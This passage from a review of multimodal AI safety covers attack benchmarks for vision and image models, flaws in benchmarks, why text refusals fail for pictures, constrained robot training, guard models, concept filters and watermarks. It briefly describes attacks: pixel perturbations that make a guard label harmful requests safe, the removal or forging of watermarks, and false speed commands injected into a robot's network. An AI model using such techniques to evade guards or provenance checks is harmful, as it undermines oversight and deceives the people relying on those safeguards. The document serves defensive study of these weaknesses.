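The attacks involving images differed from the others, so all five models' apparently better resistance to them is probably misleading. For images, Ma and colleagues used fixed collections of published attacks because they considered crafting new attack images for each model too slow and unstable. The high scores therefore show resistance to known attacks, and a determined attacker might do better. The report's abstract states that every model became much less safe under attack, but with images GPT-5.2 scored higher under attack than on the standard tests, and Grok 4.1 Fast's score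 barely changed.

The results for image generators depend heavily on how one counts refusals. On 315 standard harmful prompts, Ma and colleagues counted both refusals and harmless pictures as safe. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 52% and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored 40%, although the report's own summary gives 60% and 48%. For the attacks, they counted only harmless pictures as safe. Under the stronger of two attacks, the results were as follows:

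| Content | Generator | Refused | Harmful picture | Harmless picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Nano Banana Pro | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| Nudity | Seedream 4.5 | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Hate | Nano Banana Pro | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Hate | Seedream 4.5 | 11% | 84% | 5% |

By the report's measure, Nano Banana Pro was much safer than Seedream 4.5 on nudity, at 73% against 30%. But it produced twice as many harmful pictures, because Seedream 4.5 refused more than half of the requests. On hateful content, Nano Banana Pro was safer by both measures.

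### What the new tests cover

Even this broad comparison left out sound, video and robots. Specialised benchmarks have filled part of the gap, most clearly for generated video. The 2023 survey included none for generated video. Less than three years later there were at least eight, counting the one by Jiang and colleagues and the seven earlier ones they list.

Safety evaluations cover generated sound much less. Several benchmarks now use spoken requests, including AudioTrust, which has 600 safety tests, but they judge the model's answers and not the quality or identity of a generated voice. Multi2AV-Safety judges generated sound as part of a video, but none of its harm categories (violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate and politically sensitive content) is specifically about imitating a real person's voice. Developers already use reinforcement learning to make voice cloning more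 accurate, as Sun and colleagues did with F5R-TTS.

### What a safety score measures

Adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily improve measurement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, first released in January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% test only for risks that researchers have already defined, 89% use a fixed set of data, and 68% cover only a single exchange with the model. Most also score safety only as pass or fail, which gives a crude joke the same weight as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm.

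The risk to the public depends on how often people make each kind of request, as well as on the model's failure rate. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older language model. It refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate, so it failed to refuse hateful requests about twice as often. Hateful requests were also almost three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. Together, these figures suggest that the model fails to refuse about six times as many hateful requests as self-harm requests in real use. Similarly, the 34% for Seedance 2.0 comes from a set of requests built to cause harm, and its importance outside the laboratory depends on how many people send such requests.

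In November 2026, Barrios and Barrios examined whether benchmarks that label situations as safe or unsafe test a model's understanding of the scene. They found the clearest fault in MSSBench, which pairs each question with a safe picture and a dangerous one. In its chat section, the dangerous pictures tend to have larger dimensions and file sizes. A rule that labels a picture unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels gets 82.3% of the labels right without using the picture's content. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule, with 88.4%.

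This makes a score of around 80% poor evidence that a model understood the danger, though it doesn't prove that the other models relied on image size. Barrios and Barrios built a corrected set of 88 pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 got 92% right on that set, so the fault doesn't explain its original score.

In other benchmarks, the wording of the request reveals much of the answer. On HoliSafe, the best of the 14 open models ranked an unsafe case above a safe one 91% of the time from the request alone, while the best result with the picture included was 89%. On ASIMOV, adding the picture raised the best result from 76% to 88%. Safety tests can legitimately include requests that name a danger, but a model can respond to these correctly without understanding the picture.

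Models may also respond unsafely even when they label a scene correctly. In one MSSBench example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. The question is paired with either a picture of a rail yard from above or one showing that the user is standing on the track. Barrios and Barrios gave both pictures to two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B. Both models rated the scene on the track as riskier, and LFM2.5-VL-3B correctly labelled it unsafe. But when the researchers asked the camera question without mentioning safety, both models explained shutter speeds and neither warned about the track.

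A judge that can't see the picture would probably pass an answer that is unsafe only because of what the picture shows, such as advice about shutter speeds for a photographer standing somewhere dangerous. This may have affected the January 2026 comparison, in which Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to judge answers to questions about images. Jiang and colleagues, who tested a version of Qwen3Guard, describe it as text-only. One of Ma and colleagues' four standard image tests, SIUO, combines harmless pictures with harmless questions that together lead to an unsafe answer. All five models got their highest scores on it, between 87% and 98%, and Ma and colleagues conclude that models handle such combinations comparatively well. Some of that apparent success may be due to the judge not seeing the pictures.

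## Safety training outside text: what carries over and what must be redone

Developers often make a model that reads pictures by attaching a vision encoder to a language model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Benchmarks that combine text and pictures suggest that the refusals often fail when a request includes a picture. A benchmark score alone can't show whether the model misunderstood the request or understood it and answered anyway.

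Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *MMALIGNER*. They gave four open models 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each in two versions, plain text and text with a picture. On average, the refusal rate was about 32 percentage points lower with pictures. Two models from the LLaVA family almost never refused the picture versions. Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision refused about half of them, compared with roughly four in five of the text versions. Two commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, also refused less often with pictures, by 26 and 22 points.

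The two commercial models also served as judges, and each found that at least 97% of the harmful pairs had the same meaning in both forms. GPT-5.4-mini then classified the open models' answers that weren't refusals. It found that 83% to 98% of them, depending on the model, engaged at least partly with the harmful request, so the models had usually understood it. The published percentages are consistent with very small samples, perhaps only 16 answers for one model, so this second check is less precise than the percentages suggest.

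The size of the fall is also uncertain. In a later test in the same paper, on 772 requests apparently drawn from the same 972, LLaVA refused about a quarter of the picture versions, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the earlier test. Using the later figures for all four models would reduce the average fall from 32 points to about 19. Some answers that aren't refusals are also harmless. In the later test, the models refused fewer than two fifths of the requests, but a separate safety classifier judged more than three quarters of their answers harmless.

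### Where refusals begin inside a model

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called representations, and passes them to the next. In October 2024, Xu, Pang and colleagues proposed in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* that refusals begin in particular layers, and that harmful pictures don't produce the representations those layers respond to.

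Researchers collected 20,531 pictures of things such as guns, gore and pornography, and had an AI model write a caption for each. They then asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. All three refused the captions about as often as the language models they were built from, so adding vision had not damaged safety in text. But they refused very few of the pictures. Some pictures showed only alcohol, cigarettes or knives, which a model can often describe without doing harm, so the difference between refusals for pictures and captions is more informative than either refusal rate alone.

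Xu and colleagues looked for where refusals begin by checking which words each layer made more likely. In certain layers, the probability of words such as "sorry" rose the most. In those layers, the representations of a picture and its caption were much less alike than their similar meanings would suggest.

The researchers then tried to correct the mismatch by hand. If $I_k$ is the representation of one piece of the picture at a given layer and $T$ is the representation of the caption, they replaced $I_k$ with

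$$I_k+\text{mean}(T)$$

for every piece of the picture. The models refused many more harmful pictures, especially when the researchers made the change at the layers where refusals begin. However, adding the caption's representation also gives the model a text description of the harm. The test shows that the refusal layers still work when a picture is present, but not that the picture's misplaced representation is the whole problem.

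MMAligner ran a stricter test that didn't add a caption. It measured the average difference between the representations of harmful text that a model refused and those of harmless text, which gave a direction that leads towards refusal. It then moved the representations of 50 harmless requests with pictures per model in that direction, and the models refused between 68% and 92% of them. A move of the same size at right angles to this direction led to refusals in at most 18% of cases.

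In Qwen2.5-VL, about nine in ten harmful text requests had representations beyond the refusal threshold, but fewer than half of the picture versions did. This is good evidence that the refusal mechanism learned from text survives, but that many harmful pictures fail to trigger it.

### When training in text does protect other inputs

Text training can still give some protection. Xu and colleagues tested unlearning, which Chakraborty and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2024. This method uses text alone to train a model to stop producing harmful content. The resulting model refused about 13% of the harmful pictures on average, compared with about 1% for a LLaVA model built on the same language model. That LLaVA model refused about 33% of the captions, so unlearning closed only part of the gap.

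Speech has given more encouraging results. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reported that refusals learned in text largely carried over to speech.

How developers add the new modality probably explains much of the difference. LLaVA's developers connected a vision encoder to an existing language model using training data with few harmful examples, so that training did not require the model to refuse harmful pictures. OpenAI instead trained GPT-4o as a single network on text, pictures and sound. Speech may also be easier than pictures, because a spoken request contains the same words as a typed one, while a model has to interpret a picture. Unlearning may carry over because it changes what the model writes, and the answer is text whether the request came as text or as a picture. None of these studies varied one condition at a time, so they can't show how much each matters.

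### Repairing refusals, and teaching new ones

If the refusal mechanism is intact, restoring refusals should take much less data than building a new mechanism. Xu and colleagues retrained the connection between vision and language to bring a picture's representations closer to those of its caption. The model's refusal rate rose to about 21% on average, even though they didn't train it to refuse harmful pictures.

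The MMAligner repair is more direct and needs only 200 matched pairs of requests. Training moves the representations of harmful picture requests just past the refusal threshold, with a penalty for going much further, and holds those of harmless requests in place. The four models then refused more than 99% of the harmful test requests, and their scores on two general tests of picture understanding fell by less than 2% on average. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data, the models refused 67% of the harmful requests. Another method raised this to 100% but also made the models refuse many harmless requests, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't show that a repair is good.

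Zhang and colleagues limit their method to harm that someone could also express in text. A model can't reuse a text refusal for a danger that exists only in a picture, so developers have to teach it to recognise such dangers from new examples. Liu, Nie and colleagues did this in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (May 2024), using unsafe pictures in six categories. They added parts to LLaVA that estimate the type and level of risk in a picture, then trained the language model to use that information. On a safety benchmark judged by GPT-4, the average score rose from 6.39 to 8.26, slightly above the 7.92 of GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time.

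In the same comparison, a version of LLaVA trained with RLHF scored 5.37, below the original model. Applying RLHF in a new modality therefore doesn't necessarily make models safer. The effect depends on which responses human raters prefer.

Safety researchers have also adapted the standard training techniques to reduce harm. Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be helpful while keeping harm below a set limit, appeared in October 2023. Safe RLHF-V extended it to models that read images in March 2025. SafetyDPO used DPO to make image generators safer in December 2024. SafeGRPO appeared in late 2025.

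### A limit on what a robot may damage

Refusing bad instructions is only a small part of robot safety. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, point out that a content filter can't undo a movement, that a safety check may take longer than the robot has to react, and that small errors build up over a long task. Robot models may already contain some of the information needed for safe movement. *Act on What You See* reports that vision-language-action (VLA) models distinguish people from objects internally and contain signals of coming collisions, but that imitation training fails to turn this information into suitable movements.

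GRAPE had used DPO to reduce collisions in 2024 by building safety into its ranking of attempts. In March 2025, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, kept safety separate from success. They gave the robot a reward for completing its task and a cost for breaking safety rules, then looked for the policy with the most reward whose average cost stayed within a limit $b$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_{\text{reward}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{cost}}(\pi)\le b$$

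A standard way to train under such a limit is to maximise

$$J_{\text{reward}}(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_{\text{cost}}(\pi)-b\right)$$

and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ along the way. When the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and violations become more expensive. When the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. Suppose a detour gives up 1 point of reward but avoids four collisions, each with a cost of 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, avoiding the collisions is worth only 0.4 points, so training favours pushing through. If the robot keeps exceeding its limit and $\lambda$ reaches 0.5, avoiding them is worth 2 points and training favours the detour.

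The team trained a simulated robot that has an arm and moves around homes. They used 150,000 indoor scenes and included five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles the robot has seen but that are now out of view, fragile objects close together, objects balanced near an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. They limited cost to 20% of the level reached by FLaRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve task success alone. The table gives each method's success rate and average cost per attempt.

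| Task | FLaRe (success only) | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA (cost limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82%, cost 12.4 | 75%, cost 4.8 | 87%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91%, cost 7.1 | 92%, cost 7.5 | 93%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 61%, cost 43.4 | 45%, cost 18.2 | 64%, cost 8.1 |

With the adjustable penalty, total violations across the three tasks were 84% lower than FLaRe's, and the robot succeeded slightly more often. The fixed penalty, which subtracts violations from the reward at a constant rate, made the robot safer on two tasks but less successful. The researchers tried several other fixed penalties, and none that met the limit on violations succeeded as often as the adjustable one.

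Training for success alone can make a robot more dangerous. On the combined task, the original policy, trained only to imitate demonstrations, succeeded 14% of the time and had a safety cost of 14.0. FLaRe raised its success rate to 61% and its cost to 43.4. In tests where the task was nearly impossible, the imitation policy's cost was 14.6, FLaRe's was 71.7 and SafeVLA's was 2.2. FLaRe's policy kept taking risks, such as colliding repeatedly, without getting closer to the goal, while SafeVLA's tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop.

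The choice of training scenes mattered as much as the formula. When the team trained with the same cost limit in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, the cost on the object-finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, slightly worse than when they trained with a fixed penalty and included the hazards.

These costs count violations without weighing how bad they are. A robot that keeps bumping into a wall in a tight corner can add a point at every step, while knocking a knife off a table adds only one. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) notes that the measure is defined only for SafeVLA's own test environment, which makes it hard to compare with other robot models. The SafeVLA team also ran the trained policy on a real two-armed robot and reported that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but this was a demonstration on one picking task, not a measured test.

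The limit also applies to the average over many attempts, so a single attempt can exceed it. It may not hold in new surroundings either. Changing the colours in the simulated scenes raised the cost of the combined task to 15.3, above the roughly 8.7 that the 20% rule would allow. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft goal, because nothing enforces the rules once the robot is running.

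*SafeVLA* nevertheless became the usual point of comparison. It was the only training method cited in the safety discussion of *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025. Later work tries to fix its weaknesses. *SafeDojo* (2026) lets the policy practise inside a learned video model that predicts collisions, so it can make mistakes without damaging anything. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. It trains the policy for reward while the robot can stay safe and for returning to safety when danger is near, so the two goals no longer compete at every step. Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports an average safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's and a success rate 13 points higher.

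### How other rewards can drown out safety

Developers who use GRPO often simply add a safety score to the other scores. This can fail even if they give every score the same weight. *APEX* (2026), a paper on training image generators with several rewards, shows that a score that varies widely within a group of outputs can dominate one that varies little, because GRPO compares outputs by their total score.

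Suppose a generator makes four pictures of a sign, and each picture gets two scores. The first is 1 if the lettering is readable and 0 if it isn't. The second, for safety, ranges only from 0.90 to 1.00.

| Picture | Lettering | Safety | Advantage from the total | Advantage if each score is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, less safe | 1 | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Unreadable, safer | 0 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0 |
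| Readable, safer | 1 | 1.00 | +1.09 | +1.41 |
| Unreadable, less safe | 0 | 0.90 | −1.09 | −1.41 |

When training uses the total score, it reinforces the readable but less safe picture almost as strongly as the readable and safer one. It also discourages a safer picture if its lettering is less readable. APEX computes a separate advantage for each score and adds them, as Xue and colleagues did, then normalises the sum. This gives both scores equal influence, and training reinforces only the picture that does well on both.

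None of the four rewards in the APEX experiments measured safety, so applying the result to safety is an inference, though the arithmetic is the same. Ordinary training with equal, fixed weights raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's lettering accuracy from 59% to 88%, but its beauty score only from 5.39 to 5.51. Training with APEX raised them to 83% and 5.92. Each figure comes from a single training run, and APEX also adjusted the weights during training, so separate normalisation may explain only part of the difference. Liu, He and Li describe a similar method, Multi-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately and can include a safety reward.

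Separate normalisation can also amplify small errors in the safety score when all the pictures in a group are about equally safe. LongCat-Video's developers had this problem with small groups of videos.

Even when all goals have equal influence, a very good result on one can make up for a serious failure on another. An answer that scores 1 for correctness and 0 for safety has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on both. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) therefore subtract a penalty when an output's scores are far apart, which favours the second answer. On a benchmark of medical questions, their largest language model scored 0.254, compared with 0.207 for a method without this penalty. They tested only text models, so the benefit for pictures or robots is unproven.

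Changing how the scores are combined can't help with a harm that rarely appears in training. If a generator makes an unsafe picture once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 24 pictures will include one only about 2% of the time. In the other groups, the pictures' safety scores barely differ, so training learns almost nothing from comparing them. Developers have to produce the dangerous situations deliberately, as SafeVLA did by filling its simulated homes with hazards.

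## Filters, provenance marks and limits on robots

Safeguards outside a model, such as filters, watermarks and limits on a robot's movement, can work when the model's training fails, and developers can often change them without retraining.

### How a guard model works

Online platforms had automatic moderation tools before chatbots became popular. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, considered them a poor fit for AI conversations. Each tool enforced a fixed set of rules, and none distinguished between a user's request and a model's answer. In December 2023 the team, at Meta, released a guard model, a small language model fine-tuned to check both. Its input has four parts:

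1. a written policy that lists categories of unsafe content;
2. an instruction to check either the user's messages or the model's answers;
3. the conversation;
4. the required output, which is "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the categories violated.

In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The answer breaks the rule against helping to plan crimes, even though the question is harmless.

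The policy is part of the input, so developers can change the rules without retraining the guard. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe", so the guard learned to apply the policy it was given instead of a fixed definition of harm.

The first word of the output also supplies a score, because the guard assigns a probability to each possible word. For a guard that answers yes or no to whether content breaks the policy, the basic formula is

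$$\text{score}=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.60, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or 0.33. A service that blocks everything above 0.5 would let this content through, while a service for children might set the threshold at 0.2 and block it. The lower threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless content.

### From text to every modality

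Eleven months later, *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) extended Meta's guard to conversations about pictures. In Meta's own test, the guard caught 92% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. It caught only 62% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. Requests are harder to classify because they can be ambiguous. If someone sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the right label depends on which object they mean, and the answer usually makes that clear.

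Checking answers also protects better against attackers than checking requests. Chi and colleagues used the guard's public weights to make small changes to the pixels of pictures in 100 harmful conversations. The guard then labelled 70% of the harmful requests safe, up from 21%, but only 22% of the harmful answers, up from 6%.

Llama Guard 3 Vision checks written answers but not generated pictures. Google introduced a text guard in *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, July 2024), then a guard for photographs and generated pictures in *ShieldGemma 2* (April 2025). In Google's own tests, the picture guard caught 90% to 92% of the pictures that broke each of three policies, on sexual, dangerous and violent content. It isn't designed to catch harm that arises from the combination of a picture and the words written on it. Meta's Llama Guard 4, also from 2025, handles both text and pictures.

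SafeWatch, which appeared in December 2024, checks a finished video against a written policy and explains its verdict. Work on sound followed in 2025, when Nvidia's Nemotron project published a set of safety examples with sound that developers can use to test guards. In December 2025, *OmniGuard* (2025) presented what it calls the first family of guards for text, pictures, video and sound together.

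Two months later, *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train another guard for all four. The researchers first trained a model to imitate larger models' written reasoning on 181,000 examples. For GRPO, they kept only the examples on which the model's repeated answers disagreed, because answers that all score the same provide no training signal. The reward was half a point for labelling the request correctly and half a point for labelling the response correctly, with a deduction for long reasoning when both labels were right.

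The table shows how well four models identified harmful requests. The F1 score falls when a model misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones.

| Model | Text | Pictures | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 63% | 39% | 53% | – |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 80% | 76% | 69% | – |
| Qwen3-Omni (a general model) | 77% | 47% | 45% | 84% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 82% | 92% | 81% | 86% |

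The choice of tests favours the newest guard, because four of the five picture tests and three of the five video tests come from collections that also supplied its training data. SafeWatch, an older specialist, has results for three of the video tests and was more accurate than the newest guard on two of them, scoring 96% against 90% on one and 80% against 57% on the other.

GuardReasoner-Omni also has a weakness that its average score for sound doesn't show. It scored almost 100% on two sets of spoken harmful requests but only 45% on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech, even though it had trained on MuTox examples. None of the five sound tests covers imitation of a real person's voice. When Jiang and colleagues tested the smaller version on requests that mixed modalities, it caught 71.5% of the harmful ones.

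### Pictures and captions together

A filter that checks only text will pass a harmless caption attached to an unsafe picture, while one that checks only the finished video acts after the harmful content exists. In *ConceptGuard*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to intervene earlier, in a generator that turns a picture and a caption into a video.

Their software turns the picture and the caption into lists of numbers. A small network then combines them and decides how much weight to give each. It compares the result with 200 unsafe concepts, such as "shooting" and "self-harm". If the best match scores above a threshold, the software changes both inputs. An image editor alters the picture to remove the best-matching concept. For the caption, the software takes the 15 best matches and removes their meaning from the words that carry it:

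$$t_{\text{safe}}=t-Pt$$

Here $t$ is the list of numbers for a word, and $Pt$ is the part in the direction of the unsafe concepts. If a word had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6), and the unsafe concept lay entirely along the first, removing $Pt$ would leave (0, 0.6). The generator uses the altered numbers only for the first noise-removal steps, which largely determine what the video will show.

The detector was right 97.6% of the time on Ma and colleagues' own test data. When the picture was unsafe but the caption was safe, it was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a much larger general model. On 100 unsafe prompts, the full method reduced the share of harmful videos from 90% to 10%. Editing only the picture left 62% harmful, and an earlier method that alters only the text left 80%.

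An AI model judged these videos. Every prompt was unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would spoil a harmless video. In all the unsafe test data, the picture, the caption or both were harmful by themselves, so the results also don't show whether ConceptGuard can detect the hardest case, harm that exists only in the combination of picture and caption.

### A safety judge for robots

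The same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on the objects involved. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) uses this to separate a robot's judgement from its skill. It pairs simulated scenes that require almost the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. In another, it hands a baby a harmless object or a dangerous one. A robot that can do the safe task but stops before the dangerous one has probably recognised the danger. If it can do neither, its failure doesn't show whether it is safe.

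The researchers trained four robot models on demonstrations of ten safe tasks. As the models improved at these tasks, they also improved at dangerous versions they had not been trained on. The most capable model, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. In 61% of the dangerous attempts it reached a point where harm was imminent, so many of its failures were due to a lack of skill rather than caution. On a real arm, with a mannequin in place of a baby and a disconnected power strip, π0 completed 46% of the safe tasks and 40% of the dangerous ones.

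The researchers tried a separate judge as one remedy. This was a vision-language model that received the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, and output "allow" or "refuse". If the output was "refuse", the robot would hold still. The table shows the results for the larger of two judges.

| Hazard | Dangerous actions caught | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
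| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Injury to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge missed every danger to property. In one case it scored the risk of throwing away valuables at only 0.1 out of 1, because it didn't classify this as harmful. A clearer policy might correct that error, but the false alarms for fire would still make a kitchen robot frustrating to use.

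The judge relied more on the text than on the picture. It caught 92% of dangerous actions overall when given only the text, but 24% when given only the picture. Giving it both reduced the share of safe actions it wrongly blocked from 25% to 14%.

The checks are also slow, taking 3.04 seconds each with this judge and 1.17 seconds with the smallest model timed. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel about 75 centimetres during the slower check. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the judge out of the control loop. The judge checks the task at the start and again about every 20 control steps, while the robot continues under the latest verdict. If a child reaches into the scene between checks, that verdict may be out of date.

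Training the robot to refuse avoids this delay. When the researchers added automatically generated examples in which the arm approaches a danger and then withdraws, π0's completion rate on dangerous tasks fell from 33% to 4% in simulation and from 40% to 0.4% on the real arm. Its success on safe tasks did not fall. But the refusal examples appear to have covered the same kinds of danger as the tests, and most of the remaining failures in simulation involved pairs that looked very similar, so the method may work less well on unfamiliar dangers.

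### Limits on force, speed and space

Industrial robots have long had safeguards that require no understanding of the scene. A controller can cap an arm's speed, stop it when a sensor measures too much force, or keep it out of a zone where people work. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces these safeguards through successive standards. ISO 10218 covers hazards from industrial robots, including faulty parts. ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016 for robots that work beside people, sets limits on force, pressure and energy based on what the human body can tolerate.

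These limits are older than today's VLA models and work with any of them, because the controller only compares a measurement with a fixed number. Unlike SafeVLA's cost limit, a force limit applies to every movement. But a robot could still do something dangerous without exceeding any limit, such as gently handing a knife to a child or slowly placing a phone on a hot stove, so it also needs a safety judge or refusal training.

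Physical limits can also fail if an attacker sends commands at a lower level than the one where the limits are enforced. Feng and colleagues describe an attack in which an intruder joins a robot's internal network and sends a false speed command that pushes a motor beyond its safe range. The command never passes through the AI model, so neither refusal training nor a judge would stop it, but a limit built into the motor controller or the hardware could.

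Other attacks begin at the sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, describes how an error in perception can spread into planning and movement. For example, an altered stop sign can mislead a self-driving car. A safety judge that uses the same camera could be misled too. The survey finds that methods for combining several sensors are fragile, so adding sensors doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

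Feng and colleagues argue that companies still concentrate on accuracy and cost and often add security late. They recommend checking both the meaning of each proposed action and whether it is within the robot's physical limits. Some robots now also plan or train with generated video, which exposes them to the weaknesses of video generators. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of adequate content safeguards in those generators as an unsolved problem.

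### Watermarks came to images before text

Guard models spread from text to other modalities, but Google's SynthID watermark started with images. Google announced SynthID in August 2023, four months before Llama Guard, and extended it to audio later that year and to text and video in 2024. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

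SynthID adds a hidden signal to each image after generation, so the same system works with any image generator. Gowal and colleagues trained one network, $f$, to add the mark and another, $g$, to detect it:

$$\min_{f,g}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))),\text{marked}\big)+\ell\big(g(\tau(x)),\text{unmarked}\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $\tau$ is a random edit such as cropping or compression, and $\ell$ penalises wrong answers from the detector. The condition on the right limits the visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked picture. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the mark easier to detect after editing but also easier to see. The mark can also carry a short message, such as the name of the model that made the picture, but a longer message is harder to recover.

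Images have plenty of room for such a signal. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture contains more than three million colour values, and software can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing. But Gowal and colleagues had more trouble with black-and-white images, simple logos and large areas of even colour, where small changes are easier to see.

Text has far fewer places to hide a mark, and each change replaces a whole word or part of one. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) therefore changed how a language model chooses among likely words. They explain that developers had not used text watermarks in products because of strict requirements for quality, detection and computational efficiency.

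A watermark in text is harder to detect when the text is short or has been edited. In a simplified scheme, a secret key marks half of all words as favoured, and the model chooses favoured words 60% of the time instead of 50%. A 200-word answer would then contain about 120 favoured words, which unmarked text would reach by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. A 50-word answer would contain about 30, which unmarked text would reach about one time in ten. If someone rewrote half of the 200-word answer, the expected number would fall to 110, which about 9% of unmarked texts would reach. Some answers, such as the name of France's capital, barely allow a mark at all because the model has almost no choice of words.

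Image watermarks survive ordinary editing much better than they survive a determined attacker. Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, with the detector set to flag only 0.1% of unmarked pictures. Across many common edits, SynthID missed fewer marked pictures on average than the other methods they compared. They also point out that earlier tests made watermarks look more reliable than they were, because those tests often left out simple changes such as small rotations, mirroring and added noise.

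Someone who wants to remove the mark can search for changes that fool the detector. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make such attacks harder, for example by limiting how often people can query the detector. Attackers may also forge a mark on a real photograph to make it look AI-generated. Because SynthID adds its image mark in a separate step, people who run an image generator themselves can skip that step.

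Content credentials are records of a file's origin that software attaches as metadata, under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). They can hold more detail than a watermark and don't alter the picture, but anyone can delete them, and software often strips them by accident. A watermark can still identify the picture after the metadata is gone, so the two methods work better together.

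## How large the lag is, and what it allows one to forecast

Measuring a technique lag requires a starting date and an arrival date. The simplest arrival date is the first published working use in a new modality. The starting date is harder to choose, because it could be either when a paper first used the technique on a language model or when the technique became prominent in text. RLHF became prominent with the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, and GRPO with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DPO has no equally clear date of prominence.

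Most of the arrival dates come from papers such as *Flow-GRPO* and *MusicRL*. The date for GRPO in robots comes from *TGRPO* (June 2025), which adapted the method to a VLA model by combining scores for single steps with scores for whole attempts. There may be an earlier use.

| Technique | New use | Date | Months since first text paper | Months since prominence in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Generating images | February 2023 | 41 | 11 |
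| RLHF | Generating video | December 2023 | 51 | 21 |
| RLHF | Generating music | February 2024 | 53 | 23 |
| DPO | Generating images | November 2023 | 6 | – |
| DPO | Generating sound | April 2024 | 11 | – |
| DPO | Controlling robots | November 2024 | 18 | – |
| DPO | Generating video | January 2025 or earlier | 20 or less | – |
| GRPO | Answering questions about sound | March 2025 | 13 | 2 |
| GRPO | Generating speech | April 2025 | 14 | 3 |
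| GRPO | Generating images and video | May 2025 | 15 | 4 |
| GRPO | Controlling robots | June 2025 | 16 | 5 |

Whether spread seems to be getting faster depends on the starting date. Counted from each technique's first paper, the lag before it reached image generators was 41 months for RLHF, 6 for DPO and 15 for GRPO, which is no steady trend. Counted from when each technique became prominent, only RLHF and GRPO can be compared, at 11 and 4 months. Comparing DPO's 6 months with GRPO's 4 would also suggest that spread sped up, but the first lag is counted from DPO's first paper and the second from DeepSeek-R1, which made GRPO prominent.

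Even a consistent decline across three techniques would be weak evidence, because three different numbers arranged at random would be in descending order one time in six.

On either count, most of GRPO's lag was waiting time, since 11 of its 13 to 16 months passed before DeepSeek-R1 appeared.

### Disputed firsts and missing failures

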